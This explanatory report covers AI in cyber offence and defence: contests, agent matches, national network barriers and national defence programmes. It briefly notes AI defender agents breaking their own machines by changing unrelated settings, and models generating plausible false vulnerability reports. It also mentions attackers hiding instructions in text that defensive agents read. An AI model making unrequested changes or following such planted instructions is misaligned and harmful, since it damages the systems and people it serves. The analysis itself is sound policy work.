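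These are totals for all seven teams, so a single system may have done considerably worse. The contest was also easier than most real searches. The teams had the source code, and the organisers gave them small test programs that fed inputs into the software, which showed them where to begin.

The scoring also penalised mistakes lightly, so a team whose submissions were wrong half the time lost only about 6 per cent of its score on a challenge. Other people's mistakes are a much greater burden for the maintainers of real software. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how a language model can write a plausible but false security report in seconds, which an expert then spends hours or days checking. Attackers can also offer maintainers "fixes" that contain new vulnerabilities. Research cited in the same paper found that automated defences caught only around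 62 per cent of these.

The contest's most persuasive result was that the systems found 18 real flaws in the software in addition to the planted ones. CyberScoop reported that they automatically patched 11 of the 12 flaws in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. This gap matters because flaws in C programs often let an attacker take over the whole machine.

AI systems have since found flaws in some of the most closely studied software. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced twelve previously unknown vulnerabilities. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes the company AISLE as saying that its AI system found all twelve. This helped defenders, because AISLE told the maintainers before anyone else. But years of human inspection had left at least twelve flaws that an attacker with a similar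 system could have found. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, OpenSSL was still some way from the point where the flaws run out.

Google's AI agent Big Sleep may already have stopped an attack. Google's *A summer of security* (2025) reported that Big Sleep had found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that "was known only to threat actors". Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to use a vulnerability. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, Google declined to explain how this happened, so outsiders cannot judge how close the attackers were to using the flaw or how much the agent contributed to stopping them.

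The attackers had found this flaw first. Google caught up because its intelligence staff had picked up signs of a coming attack, which helped them direct Big Sleep's search. Few other defenders have such an intelligence service, so they might not be able to do the same with a similar agent.

### Attackers and defenders in the same contest

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between AI attackers and defenders. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team ran two agents based on Claude Sonnet 4. One agent defended its team's machine while the other attacked the opponent's. Each match ended after 15 minutes. The matches produced 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

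The attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines (28 per cent), and the defenders patched at least one flaw on 25 (54 per cent). If attackers and defenders were equally likely to succeed, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty. But patching one flaw is a lenient test of defence, and when Balassone and colleagues counted only defenders who also kept their machine's services fully available, the number fell to 11 (24 per cent). It fell to seven (15 per cent) when they also required that no attacker got in. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28 per cent.

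Many AI defenders failed because they damaged their own machines. They changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points when services stopped working.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that attackers do not have an inevitable advantage, and their results support this. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) goes further and calls the outcome "an equilibrium, not an attacker runaway", but the Balassone study was too small to show that. Under the strictest definition of defence, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a defender lead of about 4 percentage points to an attacker lead of about 30, so the result could be a tie or a large advantage for attackers.

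The design also helped defenders. They began with full administrator access, while attackers had only the machine's address. Fifteen minutes is too short for many multi-stage attacks. Defenders could also change their machines immediately, without approval or testing. This removed most of the delay that gives attackers their advantage in the patching calculation.

On the other hand, Claude Sonnet 4 is much weaker than the models that later completed AISI's cyber ranges, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. The lead company, Alias Robotics, also makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt software of this kind.

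*Certifying Ghosts* cites later tests in which defensive agents cut attackers' success to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the set-up, though the upper figure is still high. A model that a company could run on its own hardware defended as well as a frontier model. If this holds elsewhere, effective defence may not always need the most expensive AI, which would help small organisations.

### Organisations on the trailing edge

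None of these tests involved an organisation that is slow to install patches. Such organisations, which Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge", are very common. They run old software, employ too few security staff and put off basic precautions. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

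Many of these organisations have avoided serious attacks anyway, because there are far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers. A criminal will not spend $10,000 worth of an expert's time to steal $5,000, but he may well try if an AI agent can do the job for $200. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will make many such targets worth attacking for the first time. They also expect it to remove some of the clues that investigators use to identify attackers, such as reused code and working hours. If so, fewer attackers will hold back for fear of being caught.

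The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much damage slow patching can allow. WannaCry was malicious software that locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. It used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had known about for years, and hackers had leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it. But Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, and computers that had installed it were protected from WannaCry.

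Some trailing-edge organisations are large and aware of the danger. In March 2017 the US government warned the credit agency Equifax about a severe flaw in software it used. Equifax's staff patched most of their systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed at the end of July. Equifax had a security department and had accepted an audit's recommendations, made years earlier, to automate patching and compile a complete inventory of its systems, but it had not finished carrying them out.

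An AI system that continuously checked Equifax's network might have found the forgotten application, and Murphy and Stone expect such tools to improve. But each company's network is different, so someone has to connect the tool, test it, respond to its alarms and keep paying for it. An organisation that already struggles to install patches will probably struggle with this too. Tools for writing and checking code are easier to adopt because most companies use the same few programming languages.

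Faster patch-writing will not help these organisations much either. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in other companies' software, says that suppliers met its deadline, normally 90 days, for fixing almost 97 per cent of the flaws it reported. The delay usually comes after the patch exists, so an AI system that writes one in 45 minutes saves little time for a company that takes five months to install it.

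Murphy and Stone's 2025 prediction of a surge in attacks is still unconfirmed and rests mainly on economic reasoning, surveys and past cases. Their argument does fit the AI-run campaigns so far, which used familiar weaknesses, as Woodward and Rogoyski observe. They also extend the argument to countries, since a state without access to the best models is on the trailing edge too.

### Who gains, and when

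Large technology companies are best placed to gain soon because they can use AI to check their own code before release and have the staff to act on what it finds. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM study in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security saved more than $2 million per breach on average. AI probably accounts for only part of that saving, since these organisations may also be richer and better run than others, and IBM sells security products.

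Customers of these companies benefit too, as long as updates install automatically. A person whose phone updates overnight gets fixes for flaws found by some of the best AI systems in the world. The same search for flaws may harm a factory that uses an old version of the same software and never updates it, because attackers can learn about another flaw in the factory's system from each new patch.

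Over the next few years, AI will probably make many trailing-edge organisations less safe. A new model can raise their risk within months, while replacing old systems takes years. Many may also wait until they have been attacked before they spend more on security. Murphy and Stone warn that if many organisations are attacked at once, they will all try to hire the same few specialists.

Among attackers, the least skilled probably gain most, because a model can do work they could not. The best intelligence services gain speed and scale but may lose some of their stock of zero-days. A service that was saving one of the twelve OpenSSL flaws for a future crisis would have lost it in January 2026, at least against targets that install updates promptly. How much these services lose overall depends on whether they can use AI to find new flaws as fast as defenders fix the old ones.

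The longer-term outlook is better for defenders. Murphy and Stone expect AI to reduce the number of flaws per line of new code, and they think defenders' control of their own networks will eventually give them a decisive advantage in spotting intruders. In 2025, AI was still much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. If its ability to rework old code has improved as quickly as its other programming skills, the shift towards defenders may come sooner than Murphy and Stone thought. Defensive agents also create risks, since an attacker can hide instructions in the text they read.

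The time it takes to patch a flaw varies greatly between systems. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL. Many companies fixed their web servers quickly, but users of industrial control systems and network equipment had to wait weeks for the manufacturers to test and release updates. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, so their customers never received a patch.

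## Can a country protect itself by closing its networks?

A government can try to stop attackers from reaching machines that will never receive a patch. It might filter traffic at the border, prepare to disconnect the whole country from the internet, isolate its most sensitive systems, or ban technology from countries it distrusts.

How much any of this helps depends on how intruders get in. In the NCSC's data, four routes accounted for 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations: public-facing applications (such as a hospital's booking site), phishing messages, misused valid accounts and remote services (such as the gateway staff use to log in from home). *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses. It Revealed Them* (Hinton, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that state-backed attackers in recent cases also relied mainly on familiar methods, exploiting known vulnerabilities rather than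 having AI carry out the whole attack by itself. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), victims often had not installed an available patch in time.

The 88 per cent figure is limited because it combines four routes that a barrier might affect differently and counts a minor break-in the same as a disastrous one. It also comes from Britain, which has a fairly open network.

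### China's Great Firewall

The Great Firewall is the nickname for the equipment that filters internet traffic between China and the rest of the world. China began building it in the late 1990s, mainly to control what people in China read and say.

When someone in Shanghai tries to open a banned news site, their computer first looks up the site's numerical address, and the firewall can return a false one before the true one arrives. If the user already has the address, routers can discard anything sent to it. If a connection does begin, the firewall can read the site's name, which most encrypted connections still reveal at the start, and send forged messages that make both computers close the connection.

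None of these steps checks whether the traffic is an attack. Foreign customers can usually open a Chinese manufacturer's website, so foreign attackers can reach it too. The authorities could use the same equipment to block addresses that known attackers use, or to stop malicious software in China from contacting its controllers abroad. This would stop careless attackers, but a competent one can switch to a newly rented server in minutes.

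Border filtering can make a country less secure. In 2015 many Chinese programmers downloaded unofficial copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps, because downloads from Apple's servers were slow in China. Someone had altered these copies to add malicious code to every app built with them, including one version of WeChat, China's main messaging app.

The same year, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and elsewhere described the "Great Cannon", an attack system located alongside the firewall. It altered some of the traffic between foreign users and Chinese websites so that the users' browsers flooded GitHub, an American code-sharing site, with requests. Controlling traffic at its border had given China a way to attack others, whether or not it improved China's own defence.

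Filtering also has an economic cost. In a 2015 survey by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, 86 per cent of respondents said blocked websites and tools had hurt their business. The cost to China's economy as a whole is much harder to estimate, because the respondents were foreign companies with a reason to complain and the firewall has protected some Chinese companies from foreign competition.

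### Russia's "sovereign internet"

Russia's 2019 law has a different stated aim, which is to keep the Russian internet working if foreign powers cut it off. It requires network operators to install state-controlled filtering equipment. In an emergency, the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, can take over traffic routing. The law also provides for a national version of the domain name system, the internet's address book, so that people in Russia could still find Russian sites if the global system became unavailable.

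Russian officials called the country's first disconnection exercise, in December 2019, a success but published few details. Russia ran another test overnight in July 2023. During a test in December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign and some Russian services for about a day. These tests suggest that Russia can disconnect a region for a short time, but they don't show that its banks, airlines and factories could work normally for a month without foreign connections.

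Russia has mostly used the equipment for censorship. In March 2021 Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter, whose links use the short address "t.co". The filter also slowed unrelated sites whose names contain those characters, including microsoft.com and reddit.com.

In a crisis, disconnection would stop new attacks that depend on a connection from abroad. It would also stop intruders who already had access from sending commands or copying files out over the internet. But it would not remove them from the network. An intruder with years of access, as Volt Typhoon had, could leave software that carries out sabotage on a set date or when it loses contact with its controller.

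A government that waits for a crisis to close its networks may act too late, but closing them early cuts off foreign trade, payments and software updates over a threat that may never appear.

### Physical isolation

An isolated or "air-gapped" system is not connected to the internet or to any network that is. Governments use such systems for classified information, and operators use them for some industrial equipment. Unlike the Great Firewall, an air gap is meant specifically to prevent intrusion.

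Stuxnet showed that software can get into a closed network on a removable drive. A mistake can also leave such a network connected to the internet without anyone noticing. In 2016 intruders got into the South Korean military's internal network, which was supposed to be separate from the internet, because a contractor had left the two connected at a data centre. A South Korean lawmaker later said the intruders had stolen 235 gigabytes of data, including war plans. South Korea blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

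In 2016 Singapore announced that it would disconnect about 100,000 public servants' work computers from the internet, but it did not extend the rule to public hospitals. In 2018 attackers, who had probably got in through a phishing message, stole the personal details of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, the largest group of public hospitals. Singapore's deputy prime minister said that the same separation would have disrupted the attack and that the hospitals should have had it. This is plausible, since the attackers needed a connection to control the infected machines and remove the data, but one case cannot show how often separation works. After the attack, the hospitals disconnected staff computers too, and officials warned patients to expect some delays.

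Isolation also slows patching, because somebody has to carry each update across and check it. In the earlier calculation, with both sides searching ten times faster, the attacker had a 60 per cent chance of finding a flaw before a five-week patch was in place. If isolation triples the delay, that chance rises to 85 per cent. But the attacker still has to reach the machine, and if isolation independently stops more than about 30 per cent of attackers from doing so, the system is safer overall (0.85 × 0.7 ≈ 0.60). A well-run air gap should easily stop more than that, at least for a turbine controller that rarely needs to communicate outside the plant.

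Most of an economy cannot work this way. Customers have to be able to reach an online shop, and hospitals have to exchange records with each other. Isolation makes most sense for equipment that never needed an internet connection, such as supermarket fridges. techUK mentions recent attacks on fridges that were connected. A milder form of isolation is to separate old equipment from the rest of a company's network. In ITPro, Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell recommends this for machines that their owners cannot safely patch.

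### Bans on foreign suppliers

Some governments worry more about foreign equipment than about foreign traffic. A supplier could build a hidden way into its products, or its government could order it to help with spying. In 1970, for example, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, and for decades they read many of its customers' messages.

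Western governments fear something similar from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2020 Britain banned mobile operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected this and earlier restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

The public evidence against Huawei concerned poor engineering more than spying. In 2019 the board overseeing a British centre that examined Huawei's code reported serious defects, but the National Cyber Security Centre did not think they resulted from interference by the Chinese state. A ban could still be sensible, because Britain would depend on the equipment for years and China could change its behaviour in that time.

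However, banning a supplier does not keep out its government's hackers. The largest American phone companies had avoided Huawei for years when Salt Typhoon, another group linked to the Chinese state, broke into them. By December 2024 the White House counted nine American telecoms companies among the victims. The group often used known flaws in network equipment from American companies such as Cisco.

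China has the same fear about American products. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. Officials worried that the software could send confidential information abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US and Israeli cybersecurity software*. Reuters could not establish how many companies had received the order. Brasil 247's *China veta uso de produtos de cibersegurança dos EUA e de Israel*, citing Bloomberg, gives the first half of 2026 as the deadline for switching to Chinese products.

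The immediate effect may have been smaller than the list suggests, because several of the firms, including CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, said they did not sell in China. Replacing the products that Chinese companies did use could strengthen or weaken their security. Intruders have often exploited flaws in the gateways that Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks make, so replacing them would close some routes of attack. But the Chinese replacements will have flaws too, and a company that removes its old protection in a hurry may be exposed while it sets up the new one.

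Both countries have since gone further. In June 2026 China barred its government agencies from buying products made by 46 American companies, according to China Daily's *China bans government procurement from 46 US companies* (2026). In October the United States told federal civilian agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. This part of the order could be hard to enforce, because DeepSeek publishes the parameters of many of its models and a supplier can build on them without telling its customers.

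### Which routes the barriers block

The table shows how far each barrier would block the four common routes. The disconnection column applies only while a country is cut off.

| Route | Border filter | National disconnection | Physical isolation | Supplier ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-facing application | Rarely | Attackers abroad only | Yes, but the public loses access too | Only flaws in banned products |
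| Phishing | Some known malicious links | Messages from abroad only | Mostly, unless staff carry files across | No |
| Valid account | Some logins from abroad | Logins from abroad only | Yes, except for insiders | No |
| Remote service | Some connections from abroad | Attackers abroad only | Yes, but staff cannot work remotely | Only flaws in banned products |

Physical isolation blocks the most attacks, but it also removes services that people want. A supplier ban may protect against hidden backdoors, but it doesn't stop an attacker with a stolen password. The two national barriers work only against attackers who are abroad or appear to be, so they are easy to get round. Volt Typhoon sent its traffic through hijacked home and office routers in the United States, so its American victims saw connections from their own country.

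Two-factor authentication is a far cheaper way to deal with stolen passwords than cutting off a country or replacing its phone networks. It makes a stolen password much less useful wherever the thief is.

### What AI changes

AI makes it easier for attackers to try again. Suppose each malicious message has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past a filter. An attacker who sends 10 has about a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one through, but one who sends 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. ITPro reports that CrowdStrike found Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, using AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. A filter still helps against this many attempts, but the organisations behind it have to expect some to succeed.

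Attackers may also need fewer connections across the border. LameHug, malicious software that Ukrainian authorities linked to the Russian group APT28, used a language model to generate its commands. It contacted the model through an online service run by the American company Hugging Face, so blocking that service would have stopped the software from getting new commands. A model that runs on a machine inside the country needs no such connection. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has seen Russian attackers adapt and retrain open-source models. Restrictions on closed models would not stop attackers from using open-source ones either.

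An AI agent inside an isolated network could be even more dangerous. Stuxnet's makers had to work out in advance what their software would find at its target, because they could not send it new instructions over the internet. An agent could study the network after it arrived and change its plan. For now, this is difficult because a capable model needs far more computing power than most industrial equipment has, and somebody might notice a control computer running at full capacity all night. Such an agent is more likely to run on an ordinary company network with powerful servers, or on a rented server in the target country.

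AI may also make it less of an advantage that foreign attackers know little about domestic software. They once needed specialists to study an unfamiliar Chinese or Russian program, but the models that solved Zero Energy did this kind of research themselves. Domestic software also has fewer outsiders looking for flaws in order to fix them. Companies such as AISLE and Google have used their AI systems to check widely used software such as OpenSSL and SQLite, but a national accounting program is unlikely to get the same attention.

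South Korea shows the risk. It long required online banking customers to install security programs, mostly made by Korean companies. In 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that North Korean hackers had exploited flaws in such software to break into South Korean organisations. In Ukraine in 2017, attackers spread the destructive NotPetya malware through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program that many businesses used to file their taxes. The White House later put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

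China is better placed than most countries to avoid this, because it has many skilled security researchers and strong AI developers of its own. Since 2021 it has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. This helps the state organise repairs, but also gives it early knowledge of flaws it could use against others.

Closing networks can also make it harder to use AI for defence. South Korean financial companies had to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, which prevented them from using most AI services. In August 2024 the regulator began to relax the rule, partly for this reason. Companies can instead run open-weight models inside a separated network, but in AISI's tests those models were several months behind the best closed-weight models.

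### Have closed countries suffered fewer intrusions?

Nobody has published a reliable comparison of serious intrusions in open and closed countries. It would need similar organisations in both, a common definition of a serious intrusion, and equally honest reporting. Closed countries tend to report less, so a low number of known incidents in China may only mean that the public has not heard about the others. Closed countries may also attract different attackers.

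Known cases show that closing networks has not prevented serious intrusions. In 2017, WannaCry infected computers at nearly 30,000 organisations in China, according to the Chinese security company Qihoo 360. It also infected about 1,000 computers at Russia's interior ministry. In 2022, someone offered to sell what appeared to be police records on about a billion Chinese people. Researchers found that the database had been open to the internet without a password for more than a year, a flaw that filtering banned content at the border would not have fixed.

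In 2025 China accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. China said the agency first exploited a flaw in foreign-made phones and later used stolen login details. The United States has not confirmed this. If the claim is true, it supports China's distrust of foreign products, but it also shows how stolen login details can get an attacker past a barrier.

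By July 2025 Russia had spent almost six years building its sovereign internet. That month hackers forced the Russian airline Aeroflot to cancel dozens of flights. Two groups, one of them Belarusian, claimed responsibility and said they had been inside the airline's network for a year.

North Korea is the best example of low exposure, since most of its people can use only a domestic network with no link to the internet. In early 2022 an American hacker working from home repeatedly knocked the country's few internet connections offline. Most North Koreans probably didn't notice, because they had never had access. A modern economy could not get the same protection without giving up most of what it uses the internet for.

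### The reply from GCHQ

In a lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler said that some try to stay safe by keeping data within their borders and shutting out foreign technology, but "that doesn't work". She offered no evidence for this claim in the speech, which ThePrint published in full under the title *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). She proposed using the best technology from anywhere instead, while carefully managing supply chains, dependencies and data. The Stack's *GCHQ teases blueprint for agentic AI national cyber defense* quotes her as saying that sovereignty "doesn't have to mean 'made in the UK'".

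If she meant that closing networks cannot keep a country safe by itself, the cases above support her. But some barriers do work. Isolation can protect a power station's controls, and Britain's own removal of Huawei equipment suggests that managing supply chains sometimes means excluding a supplier. Her position also suits GCHQ, which relies on its partnership with American intelligence and would find closed networks harder to spy on.

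Shared code strengthens her argument. The NCSC's Richard Horne warned in June 2026 that attackers were using cloud services and open-source supply chains to spread malicious code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026). A country can ban every foreign company and still depend on code written abroad. Kylin, a Chinese operating system meant to replace Windows, is built on Linux, which programmers around the world maintain.

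The strongest argument for reducing foreign dependence is that a foreign supplier can withdraw its service, a risk that has little to do with intrusion. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft then cut off the company's service. Nayara, which runs one of India's largest refineries, lost access to its email. It went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days.

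## What are governments building to defend at national scale?

Britain plans to keep its networks open and have AI agents defend them under a programme called Cyber Shield. It would cover energy, water, health care, transport and financial services, but most of it does not exist yet. Estonian officials began by asking which functions their country could not do without. The United States has created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws.

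### Cyber Shield from announcement to funding

Dan Jarvis, Britain's security minister, announced the plan for a national cyber shield in April 2026. He said the country could not secure its most important systems just by buying ready-made products, and the Cabinet Office asked leading AI companies to help build something new. In her Bletchley Park lecture in May, Keast-Butler said GCHQ had developed a blueprint. Ministers called the project a "generational endeavour", but Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reported that the aim was to have the system running within five years.

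The NCSC published an outline of the design on 7 July. The agency promised to "test, iterate, scale" but gave no dates, as The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* pointed out. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary of the agency's November review, describes Cyber Shield as a five-year programme. Such a programme can end with only part of the system built, so this is a weaker promise than a working system in five years.

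The 2026 Budget provided £60 million for the first phase, including a £25 million fund for British companies with new ideas. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports two other sums: £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will track weaknesses across the country, and £24 million for advanced AI in public-sector defence. The three sums add up to £154 million, which matches the Budget's total for cyber defences in Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The £60 million is a small fraction of what ministers expected the Huawei restrictions to cost. It looks like enough for trials but not for a system that protects every power company and hospital.

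Public sources don't make clear which department shares responsibility for the programme with the NCSC. In July the NCSC's partner was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has since merged into a new business department, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. But techUK names the culture department as the partner.

### Red agents and blue agents

Large organisations often have a "red team" that attacks their own systems with permission and a "blue team" that defends them. Cyber Shield would use AI agents for both jobs. Muncaster (2026), in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, lists six things that the NCSC says this requires:

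- AI that is reliable and explainable enough to use on live systems
- agents that individual organisations control and that can communicate securely with each other
- automatic discovery and mitigation of flaws
- real-time sharing of information between organisations
- national scanning for exposed weaknesses
- rapid national action, such as blocking a malicious site

These might work together at a water company as follows. A national scan of British internet addresses shows that one of the company's servers runs software with a known flaw. The company's red agent tests whether an attacker could use the flaw to get from that server to the pumps. If so, the blue agent watches the server for signs of an attack and can cut it off from the rest of the network, within limits the company has set. It also sends blue agents at other companies a description of the attack. If the attack depends on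 a malicious website, the NCSC arranges for internet providers to block that site across the country. Eventually an agent would repair the flaw too.

Britain already has parts of a national-scale cyber defence. The Record notes that automated scanning of British networks exists in some form, and since 2017 the NCSC has run a service that stops public bodies' computers from reaching known malicious sites. Fully autonomous repair does not exist, and the NCSC accepts that some of the functions will need "significant progress in research".

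Repairing a flaw is harder than detecting it because a repair changes the system that people are using. The AI systems in DARPA's contest patched copies of software, so mistakes did not affect users. A water company would have to know that the patched program still controls the pumps correctly.

The organisations that own the networks are supposed to keep control of the agents on them. One reason is that British law makes it an offence to access a computer without authority, so a red agent that tries to break in will normally need the owner's consent. But Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that government bodies or regulators could also set limits on what agents do. This leaves open what happens when an owner and a regulator disagree, for instance if a regulator thinks an agent should disconnect a train operator's signalling computers and the operator refuses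 to let it.

If participation is voluntary, coverage will have gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe's point about half a border wall applies here, because an intruder who encounters a blue agent at a hospital can try the hospital's cleaning contractor instead.

Sharing warnings also creates a new target. If an attacker could send a false warning that appeared to come from another organisation's agent, it could spread in seconds, and blue agents across the country might block a legitimate service. The NCSC therefore wants the agents to have a secure way of checking who they are dealing with.

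The NCSC calls the planned system "sovereign" but wants to build it with leading AI developers, most of which are American. According to techUK, the NCSC would provide the central platform and the data, and industry would build the defensive tools. Britain would own the platform, but many of the agents might run on models that a foreign company could withdraw.

### What Britain already has

The main result so far comes from two pilots that used frontier AI in government. They have "helped identify and fix over a thousand potential cyber vulnerabilities", according to the government announcement in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers plan to extend the programme.

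The thousand flaws were only "potential" ones, so some may have been errors that no attacker could have used. The count also doesn't show how serious the flaws were, how many false reports people had to check, or how many flaws remain. A thousand trivial flaws in one old website would matter less than a single flaw in the system that pays pensions. Even so, somebody fixed these flaws, which doesn't happen in most demonstrations of AI bug-hunting.

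Another project, DROMOS, uses frontier AI to look for flaws in the government's own code. techUK reports that its pilot found hundreds of potential issues. DROMOS may be one of the two pilots or overlap with them. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study on the government's website, says that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC set up with the science department, leads the work on using frontier AI safely in government cyber defence.

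The NCSC also runs a large warning system. When researchers disclosed PHP2Shell, a group of flaws in PHP, a language many websites use, the agency sent 110,000 notifications and alerts to British organisations. Membership of its Early Warning service grew by 52 per cent in a year. These services reach organisations that will not have a blue agent for years, but they only help if someone acts on the warnings.

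### Estonia's minimum state

In 2007, after Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of the country's banks, newspapers and ministries with traffic until many stopped working. Estonia has since defended itself against sustained campaigns by a much larger adversary, and its defence planners assume that some attacks will succeed.

The paper from Nortal, *National cyber resilience in the age of AI*, sets out this approach as a doctrine. It came out in June 2026, and its co-authors include the head of Estonia's own National Cyber Security Centre, senior officials from its justice and digital ministry, and staff of two banks. This gives it more official weight than a sales brochure, though it does not bind the Estonian government. It puts six policies in the order in which a state should adopt them:

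1. **Designate the "Minimum Viable State".** The government chooses the few functions whose loss would harm life, the financial system, public order or the workings of the state, and rehearses a fallback for each.
2. **Harden the national trust backbone.** A small set of services underpins digital trust for everything else. The state makes them so secure that breaking them costs more than attackers can afford.
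3. **Raise the security baseline.** Every regulated organisation must meet a minimum standard, with stricter rules for the most important systems. A regulator can suspend an unsafe service or force it to use its fallback.
4. **Defend at machine speed, lawfully.** Defenders find out which systems they have and get rid of those they don't need. The law gives them authority in advance to act within hours, and someone reviews their actions afterwards.
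5. **Mobilise total cyber defence.** The country plans for a single national workforce of professionals, reservists, students and ordinary citizens.
6. **Defend trust through openness.** The government tells the public about attacks early, so that an attacker gains less from making it look helpless.

AI-run defence matters mainly to the fourth policy. The others would still be useful even if autonomous agents proved unreliable. Cyber Shield depends more on research that nobody has done yet.

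A calculation shows why a fallback is worth having. Suppose an attack has a 20 per cent chance of stopping a country's payment system in a given year, and a rehearsed fallback works nine times out of ten. The chance that people cannot pay is then 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1). To get the same result by prevention alone, defenders would have to stop nine out of ten of the attacks that now succeed.

A fallback helps only if the attack does not disable it too. If a backup payment system uses the same network and administrator passwords as the main one, an intruder may take down both. A paper list in a locked drawer is slow to use but hard for a hacker to reach. Fallbacks are also expensive to keep ready, because staff have to practise procedures they may never need.

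The sixth policy also has a drawback. Intruders can learn from early disclosure that the defenders have found them, and perhaps which of their methods failed. Estonia argues that many attacks on democracies aim to make the state look broken, so a government that stays silent to protect an investigation may give the attacker what he wanted. This argument is more persuasive for a highly visible attack on a bank than for covert spying, where the victim may learn more by watching the intruder for a while.

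### The American clearinghouse and Project Glasswing

A US executive order of June 2026, which also contains rules on reviewing new AI models, created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and patching of flaws. The clearinghouse is led by the Treasury, which is already the department responsible for helping American banks and other financial companies with security.

AI makes this kind of coordination more necessary. If three banks use similar AI models to check the same payment software, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Without coordination, the software's maintainers may receive three reports of the same flaw, mixed with false reports. A clearinghouse can combine the reports, check them and tell the maintainers which flaws to fix first. It can also plan the release of a patch so that the organisations most at risk are ready to install it before attackers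 have had time to study it.

The clearinghouse depends on companies reporting their flaws, and some may hesitate to tell a government that also breaks into other countries' networks. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own use, and WannaCry spread through a flaw that one agency had kept and then lost control of. A central list of unpatched flaws would also be one of the most valuable things a foreign intelligence service could steal. The clearinghouse could reduce both risks by passing reports on quickly and keeping as little as possible, but it would then know less about the overall pattern of flaws.

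Anthropic, a private company, had started a similar effort two months earlier. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as capable. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

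Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The company said more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, which explains why it held the model back and shows how much work remained for everyone else.

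Glasswing could help far more people than it gave access to, because the partners' customers get the fixes through ordinary updates. But a hospital or ministry outside the programme could not use the model to check its own code or how its machines were connected, and nobody else was likely to do that for it.

The head start was also limited, because GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and the best open-weight models were only months behind. Defenders with early access therefore had perhaps half a year before anyone could run a comparable model without supervision. That is enough time for a browser maker to fix its code and send out an update, but not for a water company to replace its old controllers.

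### Israel, the European Union and Japan

Israel announced its Cyber Dome in June 2022. Gaby Portnoy, who then led the country's National Cyber Directorate, said it would use large-scale data analysis and AI to detect attacks and coordinate the national response. The name refers to Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, but it makes the technology sound more capable than it is, because radar can detect a rocket coming from across the border, while an intruder may already have been inside a network for months before defenders notice.

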